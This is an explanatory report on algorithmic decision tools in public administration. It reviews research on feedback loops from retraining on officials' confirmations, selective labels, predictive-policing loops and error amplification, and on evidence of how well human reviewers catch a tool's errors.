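Random checks would disturb more innocent households than the model does to find the same number of breaches. If a random check finds a breach in 10% of households and the model in 15%, as assumed earlier, Rotterdam's 1,000 investigations a year using the model would find 150 breaches and disturb 850 households that had done nothing wrong. Finding 150 breaches at random would take 1,500 investigations and disturb 1,350 such households, though single mothers and people who speak poor Dutch would no longer bear more than their share of needless checks. A much more accurate model would widen this gap, so the argument for a halt depends partly on how bad the existing models are. Random checks also have the advantage of producing results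 for people whom no model would have flagged.

The government has yet to take a position on the commission's recommendations. A motion put to the lower house on 10 June asked it to carry them out (Beckerman, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). In July the interior minister told the Senate that the cabinet would respond to them together with the commission's final report (Heerma, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). Meanwhile, DUO is building a new system to detect misuse of the student grant. The education minister has promised an independent check before it goes into use, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

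Even if profiling stopped, officials' own decisions would still need to be examined. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) reported that an internal analysis at the benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. UWV's board had had the analysis since December 2025. Random selection might even out who gets checked, but it would not affect the size of any fine that follows.

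## Research since 2016 on how tools learn from officials' decisions

If a benefits agency's fraud unit fines people with foreign surnames more often than others, a tool that learns from the unit's decisions will tend to pick out the same people. Researchers have studied this copying since 2016, mainly in policing, medicine and data labelling for machine learning. Most of their evidence comes from mathematical models, simulations and experiments with paid participants, so it shows more clearly how drift can happen than how often it happens in a real authority.

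### How a verdict becomes a training label

When an official confirms the flag on the gym's clause, the case system can store the clause with the label "unfair". A model retrained on such labels learns to predict officials' verdicts, which can differ from the correct legal answer. If officials regularly confirm flags on a certain kind of lawful clause, a model that flags those clauses will count as accurate.

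*Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, describes this as a common problem in public administration. Authorities can rarely measure exactly what they care about, so they use a stand-in record, or proxy, such as a confirmed flag. Proxies often capture how an institution responded instead of what was true. For example, algorithms that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need underestimated the needs of Black patients, who generated lower costs than white patients with similar needs.

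What a tool learns also depends on the question officials are asked. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes labels that record facts from labels that record violations of a rule, and argues that the difference affects automated judgements. An official might truthfully answer yes to "Does this clause let the club change its rules?" but no to "Is this clause unfair?", because another paragraph lets members leave for free. A model trained on the factual answers would still treat the clause as a violation.

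As the model comes to match officials' habits, they disagree with it less. The authority can then save time by letting the highest-scoring cases through unread and having officials review the doubtful ones. After that, new verdicts come only from the doubtful cases, and nobody checks whether high scores are still reliable.

### How agreement can rise without a better tool

Suppose a tool flags 100 terms, of which 60 are unfair, so its precision *p* is 0.6. Officials examine a share *r* of the flags carefully and judge those correctly. They confirm the rest unread. The only flags they override are the lawful terms that they happen to examine, which make up *r*(1 − *p*) of the total. The recorded agreement between officials and tool is therefore

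1 − *r*(1 − *p*).

| Share examined (*r*) | Overrides | Recorded agreement | Lawful terms labelled unfair | Share of "unfair" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80% | 20 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 92% | 32 | 35% |

Suppose the authority has a rule to automate a type of case once agreement exceeds 90%. With this tool, agreement exceeds 90% when officials examine fewer than a quarter of the flags. The authority would then let the tool decide these cases because officials were checking less, even though the tool had not improved.

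The authority can't learn this from the agreement rate, for the same reason that Poland's 0.6% override rate could not show how well officials were checking profiles. It needs a separate estimate of *r*, for instance from seeded cases, which have known answers and are mixed in with the real flags.

The effect of the next retraining depends on *r*, the share of flags that officials read. An idealised model that can distinguish the 60 unfair terms from the 40 lawful ones, and that reproduces the labels faithfully, will give similar lawful terms a score of 1 − *r*, because officials confirmed that share of them. If officials read 80% of the flags, these lawful terms score 0.2, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so retraining corrects the mistake and the tool stops flagging them. If officials read only 20%, the same terms score 0.8 and the tool keeps flagging them. A real model would separate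 the terms less cleanly, so the tipping point need not be at one half.

### Terms that nobody examines

The formula covers only terms the tool flagged. Terms it missed usually get no verdict, and this gap in the data is known as selective labels.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues set out the problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge released that person, and the released defendants are not a random sample. The judge may also have noticed something the data do not record, such as how the defendant behaved in court. A model might therefore look better or worse than the judge merely because the outcomes for jailed defendants are missing.

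The paper's method, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the people a lenient judge released will include some a strict judge would have jailed. Researchers can use the model to select more people to jail from the lenient judge's released group, until as many are jailed as under the strict judge. They then compare how many of those still released in each group failed to appear.

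An authority could similarly compare officials who examine many flags with officials who examine few. But this method cannot help with terms below the threshold, because no official sees them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that statistical corrections also fail here because they rely on the assumption that every case has some chance of entering the labelled data. That assumption is rarely reasonable when people always dismiss certain cases.

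Reading some unflagged clauses at random is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. In the invented scan of 10,000 clauses described earlier, the tool with the 0.9 threshold left 9,880 unflagged, 92 of them unfair. An official who read 500 of these at random, at twenty minutes each, would spend about 167 hours and find four or five unfair clauses. A manager could easily see this as a waste of time, though those few clauses might be the office's only evidence about the kinds of breach its tool does not recognise.

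Newer statistical methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating AI with data from the decision system it is meant to improve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who know things that are missing from the data. It can then give only a range of possible results, and only for some measures of error. To give a single answer, it has to assume that selection was unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. A tool with a fixed threshold violates the second assumption unless the authority also examines some cases below the threshold.

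### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Selective labels create a feedback loop when the tool chooses which cases people examine and then learns from what they find. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017) proved how extreme such a loop can become.

They modelled a police officer who visits one of two areas each day, using an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The balls in the urn represent the record of past crime, and the draw represents the prediction based on it.

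Suppose a visit to area A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, about 52.4% of the new balls will be black at first. That raises the share of black balls in the urn, so the officer visits B more often and finds more crime there. Black balls always make up a larger share of the new balls than of the urn, so their share keeps rising. In the long run, the officer goes only to B, even though dividing visits in proportion to crime would send 47.6% of them to A.

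If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this, because the split settles at a random level. The starting balls determine how likely each level is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

This officer makes no mistakes and every recorded crime is real, so careful review would not have prevented the loop, which comes entirely from where the officer looks. Similarly, a consumer authority could get every verdict right and still neglect phone companies if its tool kept sending officials to gyms because they had found unfair terms in gym contracts.

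Reports from residents weaken the effect, since people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports carry half the weight in the data and match the true crime rates, the paper's formula puts 53.6% of patrols in area B, close to the correct 52.4%. If they carry a tenth of the weight, B gets 62.4%. Consumer complaints could also weaken the effect in contract enforcement, though they do not track breaches perfectly because many people never notice that a term is unfair.

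The researchers also ran simulations with the Oakland drug crime data that Lum and Isaac used in 2016 to show a similar loop in PredPol, a commercial policing tool. They divided patrols between the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model learned only from crimes that patrols discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to that area. PredPol's own allocations varied widely from one simulated year to the next.

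Their remedy is to discard some of the data. If police go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. With this filter, the simulated patrols settled around the correct shares without any change to PredPol's internal workings. The proof assumes that patrols and residents find crime at its true rate everywhere, and the researchers warn that the remedy might fail otherwise. An enforcement authority would also have to record how likely its tool was to select each case, and could not correct for a sector that had no chance of selection.

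### Error amplification after updates

In the policing model, the data are true but one-sided. A tool can also learn from labels that its own mistakes have made false. Adam, Chang and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and doctors who trust it switch from treatment to palliative care. The patient then dies, which makes the prediction look correct, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

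The researchers simulated this by changing the label of wrongly flagged patients from survival to death, with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. When the simulated doctors fully trusted the model, the false positive rate (the share of patients who would have survived but whom the model flagged) rose with each update. It rose more slowly when they sometimes relied on their own judgement.

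Without feedback, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one last trained on 1997 data, but with feedback it did worse. So regular updates, which are good practice when the labels are sound, can be worse than no updates when the model corrupts the labels.

In one of the tests, false positives increased while the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, stayed stable. The hurried office in the constructed example shows how this can happen. The tool scores unfair terms 1 and lawful ones 0.8, so it ranks every unfair term above every lawful one, but it still flags them all.

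Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, added data on income and credit risk and compared ways of slowing the decline. They define error amplification as the deterioration of a model through updates with data that its own predictions have corrupted. In most of their tests every false positive became a label, which corresponds to officials who confirm everything unread. Four of their results bear on enforcement:

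- Keeping the original training data helped. When each update discarded older cases, frequent updates did more damage than occasional ones. When the old data stayed in, frequency made no significant difference.
- Larger models deteriorated faster when there were many errors, because they could fit the false labels more closely.
- Correcting half of the false positives at random protected the model better than a stricter threshold that halved their number. The stricter threshold removed only errors with scores near the cut-off.
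- Techniques for finding mislabelled cases worked poorly on errors that the model itself had caused. On the credit data, none did better than chance. A crude rule, which left out every new case that the model had flagged, worked best on the hospital data.

The result on random correction is a reason to doubt the usual plan of letting high-scoring cases through and reviewing the rest, because nobody would review the model's most confident mistakes.

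These simulations are deliberately pessimistic. A contract authority also has an advantage over a hospital, because another official can reread a clause on file and correct its label, while nobody can find out whether treatment would have worked for a patient who has died. The 2022 paper recommends that experts record their opinion before they see the prediction, at least for a random sample, because seeing it may influence their answers.

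Feedback can also make a tool underestimate risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that updating a score that already drives interventions can make it miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities no longer match how often the predicted events occur. Suppose a tool correctly identifies gyms as likely offenders and the authority's warnings prevent most breaches. A model updated on the next year's data without accounting for those warnings will rate gyms as low risk.

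### When the loop improves the tool

Feedback does not always make a tool worse. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, worked out when it helps. In their model, people make decisions with a tool's advice, and the next version of the tool learns to reproduce those decisions perfectly. If *U*ₜ is the quality of the tool's advice in round *t*, and δₜ is what people add to it, then

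*U*ₜ₊₁ = *U*ₜ + δₜ.

The next tool is better if people improve on the current tool's advice (δₜ is positive) and worse if they make it worse. The process stops at a stable point, where people no longer change the quality of what the tool suggests. There can be several such points, some far from the best possible decisions.

To see which way δ goes in practice, the researchers had 1,408 participants each solve ten puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers knew the best answer to every puzzle. People improved on the tool's suggestions at many levels of tool quality. Some handed in worse solutions than the tool had offered, even though the two were easy to compare. Paying for good performance made no difference. From these results, the researchers estimated that performance would level off at about 92% of the maximum value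 with repeated retraining.

In the constructed example, hurried officials who read one flag in five still give the right verdict on 68 of the 100 terms, whereas treating every flag as a breach would be right for 60. Their verdicts do harm when they replace better labels, such as court rulings or the careful decisions the tool first learned from.

An authority can't easily tell whether its feedback loop is making decisions better or worse. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers could check every answer, but an authority that measures its tool only against its officials' verdicts will see close agreement either way. Sühr and colleagues therefore advise organisations to have outside experts verify decisions, or at least to train tools only on those that are probably right.

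*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a model on data that include its own past outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. According to the paper, the biases remain stable if the model is consistently calibrated. For example, if 70% of clauses of a certain type are unfair and the tool labels 70% of them unfair, the proportion in the data stays the same. If the tool always chooses the likelier label, it labels all of them unfair, and the next version learns that clauses of this type are always unfair.

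### Models that learn from approved suggestions, 2025–2026

Large language models have made it easy to suggest a label for every document and ask a person to approve it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels. They recruited 410 people online to mark themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in quotations from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

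The majority judgment of people working without help matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions on the main set of quotations. Agreement rose to between 81% and 87% when people saw the suggestions first, depending on how the screen presented them. Occurrences of one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

The researchers then used the approved labels to grade the model that had suggested them. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.47 against the labels made without its help and 0.79 against the approved ones. Its answers were the same in both tests, so the whole gain came from the change in labels.

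The people who saw suggestions did not work faster, and they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as the others. Recorded agreement can therefore rise even among people who are reading, because a suggestion can change what an attentive reader concludes. The simple formula omits this effect, since it counts each flag as either examined correctly or confirmed unread. The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and officials with legal training may be harder to sway, but the test for an unfair term also leaves room for judgement.

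Other recent work concerns what gets lost in the approved data. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), on video labelling, warns that AI suggestions can erase real differences of interpretation. It recommends keeping each person's answers instead of only the combined label. If two officials disagree about the gym's clause, storing only "unfair" deletes useful information about their disagreement. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people's attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how well they worked with its suggestions than demographic factors were, so identical confirmations from two officials may not be equally reliable.

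Some designers now try to make it harder for reviewers to approve without thinking. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications in which reviewers must select a label themselves, because an approve button would encourage automation bias. The system counts an automated judge's scores only if the judge agrees closely enough with the human labels. But reviewers still see a suggested label before they choose. Given what Schroeder and colleagues found, that suggestion could bring a judge closer to the required agreement without making the judge any better.

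### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, developers train a model to select which cases go to a person, instead of using one score threshold for every case. An older method, rejection learning, sends a person the cases where the model is uncertain. According to a 2020 paper by Adam and colleagues, rejection learning does not account for the possibility that the person is better at some kinds of cases and the model at others. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer in 2018 to account for this, and tested it on tasks such as predicting reoffending.

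In simplified form, the tool sends a case to an official when

tool's expected error > official's expected error + *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the official's time, in the same units as the errors. Suppose the tool is wrong about a certain kind of clause 15% of the time and officials 5% of the time. If *c* is 0.05, the clause goes to an official. If *c* is 0.15, the tool keeps it.

This method can protect human review. Officials would review the clauses they judge better than the tool does, such as those whose fairness depends on another paragraph. If the method halved the queue, they could spend twice as long on each remaining clause.

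It can also shrink human review to almost nothing without requiring the authority to change any written rule. One way is to raise *c*, which determines how many cases people see, though it may look like a technical setting. The other is to estimate errors from officials' own verdicts. In the constructed example, officials who read one flag in five disagree with the tool 8% of the time. If their verdicts count as the truth, the tool appears to be wrong 8% of the time and the officials never. With *c* at 0.10, the tool stops sending them these cases. Its real error rate is 40%, and careful officials would have corrected every error. Setting *c* to 0.10 thus has the same effect as the rule to automate above 90% agreement.

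Once the tool decides a type of case itself, officials stop producing verdicts on it, so the problem of selective labels returns. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) compared several methods in simulations based on a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where the outcome of a call is known only if staff investigate it. Nearly all the methods became less accurate when these outcomes were missing, and the drop was especially large for one named after Madras.

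A milder version leaves every case with the person but marks those that need attention. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested this with people who corrected boxes that a model had drawn around objects in images. Participants who were shown the model's uncertainty made fewer corrections to the boxes with high model confidence. This saves effort if the model's confidence is well calibrated, but otherwise people overlook high-confidence mistakes, so the paper advises rechecking the calibration as the model learns from new labels.

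### Verdicts that improve a tool

Experimental evidence suggests that better human verdicts produce better tools. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label images. People tend to miss a condition when it is rare. The organisers mixed in images with known answers and gave labellers feedback on them. A balanced mix of positive and negative examples among these images reduced the misses. The researchers also corrected the labellers' probability estimates for systematic error. Models trained on the corrected labels were better at detecting rare cases that were not in their training data.

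Agreement among experts can also help fill gaps. The 2021 hotline paper combines observed outcomes with experts' decisions in cases where the experts are consistent. The model can then learn even from calls that staff always screen out. In simulations, the method performed best in all but one scenario, which was a known weak spot. But consistency is good evidence only if the experts judged independently. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when those labels were already highlighted on screen. A method that relies on consistency would have treated much of this agreement as expert consensus.

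An authority can therefore learn safely from confirmations only if some of its verdicts are independent of the tool. Officials would have to judge a random sample of flags before seeing the score, as well as some terms the tool did not flag. The authority would also need to correct the stored label when a court or a second official disagrees, and keep its older, trusted labels in the training data. Sometimes it can use records that neither its officials nor the tool produced. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how researchers checked the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, against injuries recorded at a children's hospital.

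Freezing the model is simpler than retraining it on officials' decisions, and it stops hurried confirmations from changing the scores. But a frozen model keeps its existing errors, and traders may reword their terms to avoid detection. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and suggest that authorities could require periodic re-approval of systems in use. However, if re-approval is based on how often officials agree with the tool, it will pass even when they confirm its flags without reading them.

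## Research since 1999 on whether officials catch a tool's errors

The harm from retraining depends on how carefully officials check the flags. Researchers have studied these checks since the 1990s, first with students and pilots in flight simulators and later with public employees. The simulator results are discouraging, but public employees disagreed with their tools more often, sometimes for good reasons. There is little evidence on whether they keep doing so after years of use.

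### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on the map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right.

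Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, although the instruments on the same screen showed they were wrong. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

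Yet the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because its help with the 88 ordinary events outweighed the extra mistakes. An authority that looked only at total output would see such a tool as a success and might not notice that its staff had stopped checking it against other information.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can doubt a tool and still follow it, and warning them that it makes mistakes may not change what they do.

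Experienced professionals did no better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related experiment in which a cockpit display showed pilots a false engine fire message during a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

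It was hard for students to check anything in the simulator, because the joystick needed constant attention and a gauge they missed returned to normal after ten seconds. An official reading a contract at a desk has more time, at least when the queue is short.

### Dutch citizens and civil servants

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether automation bias also occurs in administrative decisions. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score out of 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation,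 so participants had to choose which source to follow.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

About nine in ten participants did not dismiss the teacher with the lowest score. Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants much the same, while civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. None of the experiments found automation bias, defined here as trusting a machine more than an equivalent human adviser.

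The researchers also looked for selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a stereotype. In the March 2020 experiment, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname in some versions. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed this teacher 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname. This is fairly weak evidence, because if the surname made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 8% of the time. There was no sign that the algorithm made the problem worse. The gap was one percentage point among people with the algorithm's score and nearly seven among people with the consultants' score, though the sample was too small to show that the two gaps differed.

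The pattern was reversed among civil servants, of whom 5.0% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.3% the one with the Dutch surname. They took part weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. They also acknowledge that the civil servants may have given the answers they thought they should give, especially as a panel with links to the government had invited them.

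The low percentages make these experiments look like stronger evidence of good oversight than they are. Participants saw the contradictory information in the same table as the score, whereas an official who checks the gym's clause has to find the paragraph that lets members leave for free. There was also no correct answer. The researchers had told participants that the score was 95% accurate, so some who rejected it may have been rejecting good advice.

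### Child-welfare officials and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, allowed researchers to study how officials responded to wrong scores in real cases. The county's screening tool scores calls to its child-maltreatment hotline from 1 to 20, and officials decide which calls to investigate. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the screen marks the call as a mandatory investigation, and an official needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

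After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some of its inputs were miscalculated, often as zero, so officials sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with officials' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

The tool did change which calls officials investigated, although they still investigated about 45% of all calls. Among calls whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

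Officials also noticed many calls that the faulty score had underrated. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who followed up then opened a case for more than half of the underrated calls, compared with 15% of the others, so the officials had evidently detected a real difference between the two groups.

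They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Officials investigated 66% of all the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval did not stop them from overriding the tool, but they still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked calls. (Some of these may have deserved it, since a correct score of 17 is also high.)

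Hotline officials screen every call, including those with low scores, so they can notice what the tool missed. Enforcement officials who read only flagged clauses can catch only false alarms, which the Allegheny officials found harder to spot.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the officials' success. The officials knew what the caller had said, and they had time to look up the family's history in the county's own records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

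Interviews also suggest that public employees rarely obey tools blindly. Snow asked frontline staff how they used algorithmic tools (*From satisficing to artificing*, 2021). Most often they combined the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Less often they ignored the tool, and they rarely deferred to it. But people can describe only the deference they are aware of. The pilots who shut down a working engine, for example, would probably have told an interviewer that they always check the other indicators.

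### Frequent overrides that leave bias in place

Officials who often reject a tool's advice don't necessarily reject it when it is wrong. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment on this in 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game about repaying money. Then 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of these people as job or loan applicants, and earned more if the person they picked had done well.

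Some of the professionals decided alone. Others received recommendations from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told them which one they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants largely relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following every recommendation. Yet they followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, and its recommendations affected their choices. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

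These participants rejected advice very often, but they rejected the biased advice no more often than the rest, so their overrides did not remove the bias. An authority that measured only the override rate would have been reassured. A very high override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as Poland's very low one.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure of whether they catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Participants given a long log of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If an authority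 asks its officials whether a new review screen helps, they could therefore say yes even if they catch no more errors with it.

### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph passing cars, and image-recognition software looks for drivers holding a phone or people not wearing a seatbelt properly. Human reviewers reject most of the cases the software flags. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for 2024.

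| Step | Number | Share that went on to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by staff of the company that runs the system | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Possible offences reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | |

The company's staff rejected about 95% of the cases the software sent them. Two people at the revenue office then reviewed each remaining case before the office issued a fine, which the driver could contest in court. The audit office explains that having the company review so many cases lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves.

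This works partly because each check is quick. Almost all the evidence is in the photograph, and a reviewer can usually see whether the driver is holding a phone. At ten seconds each, 2.7 million checks take 7,500 hours, a year's work for four or five people. At twenty minutes each, the time assumed earlier for a contract clause, they would take 900,000 hours and occupy about 500 people, more than three quarters of UOKiK's staff.

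The figures show how much people rejected, but not how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong or how many offences were among the 205.7 million assessments that nobody reviewed. Queensland's transport department audits the software weekly to check that its results are consistent with human assessments, and passes the revenue office's feedback on to the company. Like any agreement rate, this consistency means little unless the people judge independently. The Queensland Audit Office also found that the department had not yet carried out a full ethical risk assessment of the system.

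For longer tasks, careful review may not save any work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which subject experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, which defeats the purpose of the software. They then suggested concentrating on particular tests, such as those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, or those where missing points would make a student fail. An enforcement office could similarly spend most of its time on flags where a mistake would seriously harm someone. But the experts were only guessing where the AI was weak, and an office that guesses wrong will concentrate on the wrong flags.

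### Reviewers after months or years

Queensland's company reviewers see false alarms all day, which gives them a reason to keep looking, but that reason weakens as a tool improves. An official who spends twenty minutes on each flag finds a false alarm about every half hour if 30% of the tool's flags are correct. If 99% are correct, finding one takes 33 hours on average. The students in the 1999 experiment encountered an error every five or six minutes and still missed many of them. As described earlier, people who label medical images tend to miss a condition when it is rare.

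An official who reads less closely as the tool gets better may simply be responding to this arithmetic, and so may a manager who cuts the time allowed per flag. The average result is hardly worse, but the few traders or claimants whose cases the tool gets wrong are worse off because there is less chance that anyone will notice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc similarly suggest that deference could grow as officials work with tools that perform well. They point out that pilots and doctors are used to reliable automation, while many of their own participants had little experience of algorithms in government or had just read about a disastrous one. They call for experiments in which people use the same tool repeatedly, whereas their own participants made only one choice of this kind.

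Officials may also lose the skill they need to disagree with a tool. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before the centres introduced an AI aid with those performed without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients were different in the two periods, and something else may have changed at the centres. Searching a moving image is also quite unlike reading a contract. Still, the result gives some support to De-Arteaga and colleagues' worry about officials who have never worked without a tool, or no longer do.

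From 2011, judges in the US state of Kentucky had to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Stevenson found in 2018 that releases increased at first, but that most of the increase disappeared within a few years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the judges as adjusting to the tool and then returning to their earlier practice. Using a tool for longer therefore does not always make people more likely to follow it. The judges were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

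Most of the research can't show how a reviewer changes over time. The experiments with students, Dutch citizens, civil servants, and personnel and banking staff compared groups of people over a short session. The Allegheny, Kentucky and colonoscopy studies covered months or years, but they compared an institution's results before and after it adopted a tool. If some staff were replaced in that time, such a comparison can't separate the newcomers' habits from changes in the people who stayed. To observe drift in practice, researchers would need to follow the same officials for months and regularly give them seeded cases.

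### Conditions for careful review

Officials need time to catch a tool's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on a tool. Polish officials gave lack of time as one of the reasons they left profiles unchanged. But more time helps only if officials know what to check, and the Dutch benefits officials did not.

The Allegheny study is the best evidence for the value of independent information. The students in the simulator also had independent information, from gauges that were always right, but they often failed to use it. One difference is that hotline officials could hardly avoid theirs, because handling the call was their job, while the students had to look away from another task to check a gauge. Making information part of an official's normal work may therefore matter more than making it available on the system.

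Officials also need the authority to reject a flag, and to feel able to use that authority. In Allegheny, staff overrode the tool even though they needed a supervisor's approval. But in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, professionals saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. Only 13 people, all volunteers, took part in that stage. Snow found that being able to modify a tool and seeing value in it also influenced how staff used it.

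Laboratory studies can easily miss these pressures. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research has concentrated on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected the setting in which they work. Based on a study of a profiling algorithm in Poland's employment services, it identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology. A better screen changes only the technology, so it won't help an official whose manager judges staff by how many cases they close.

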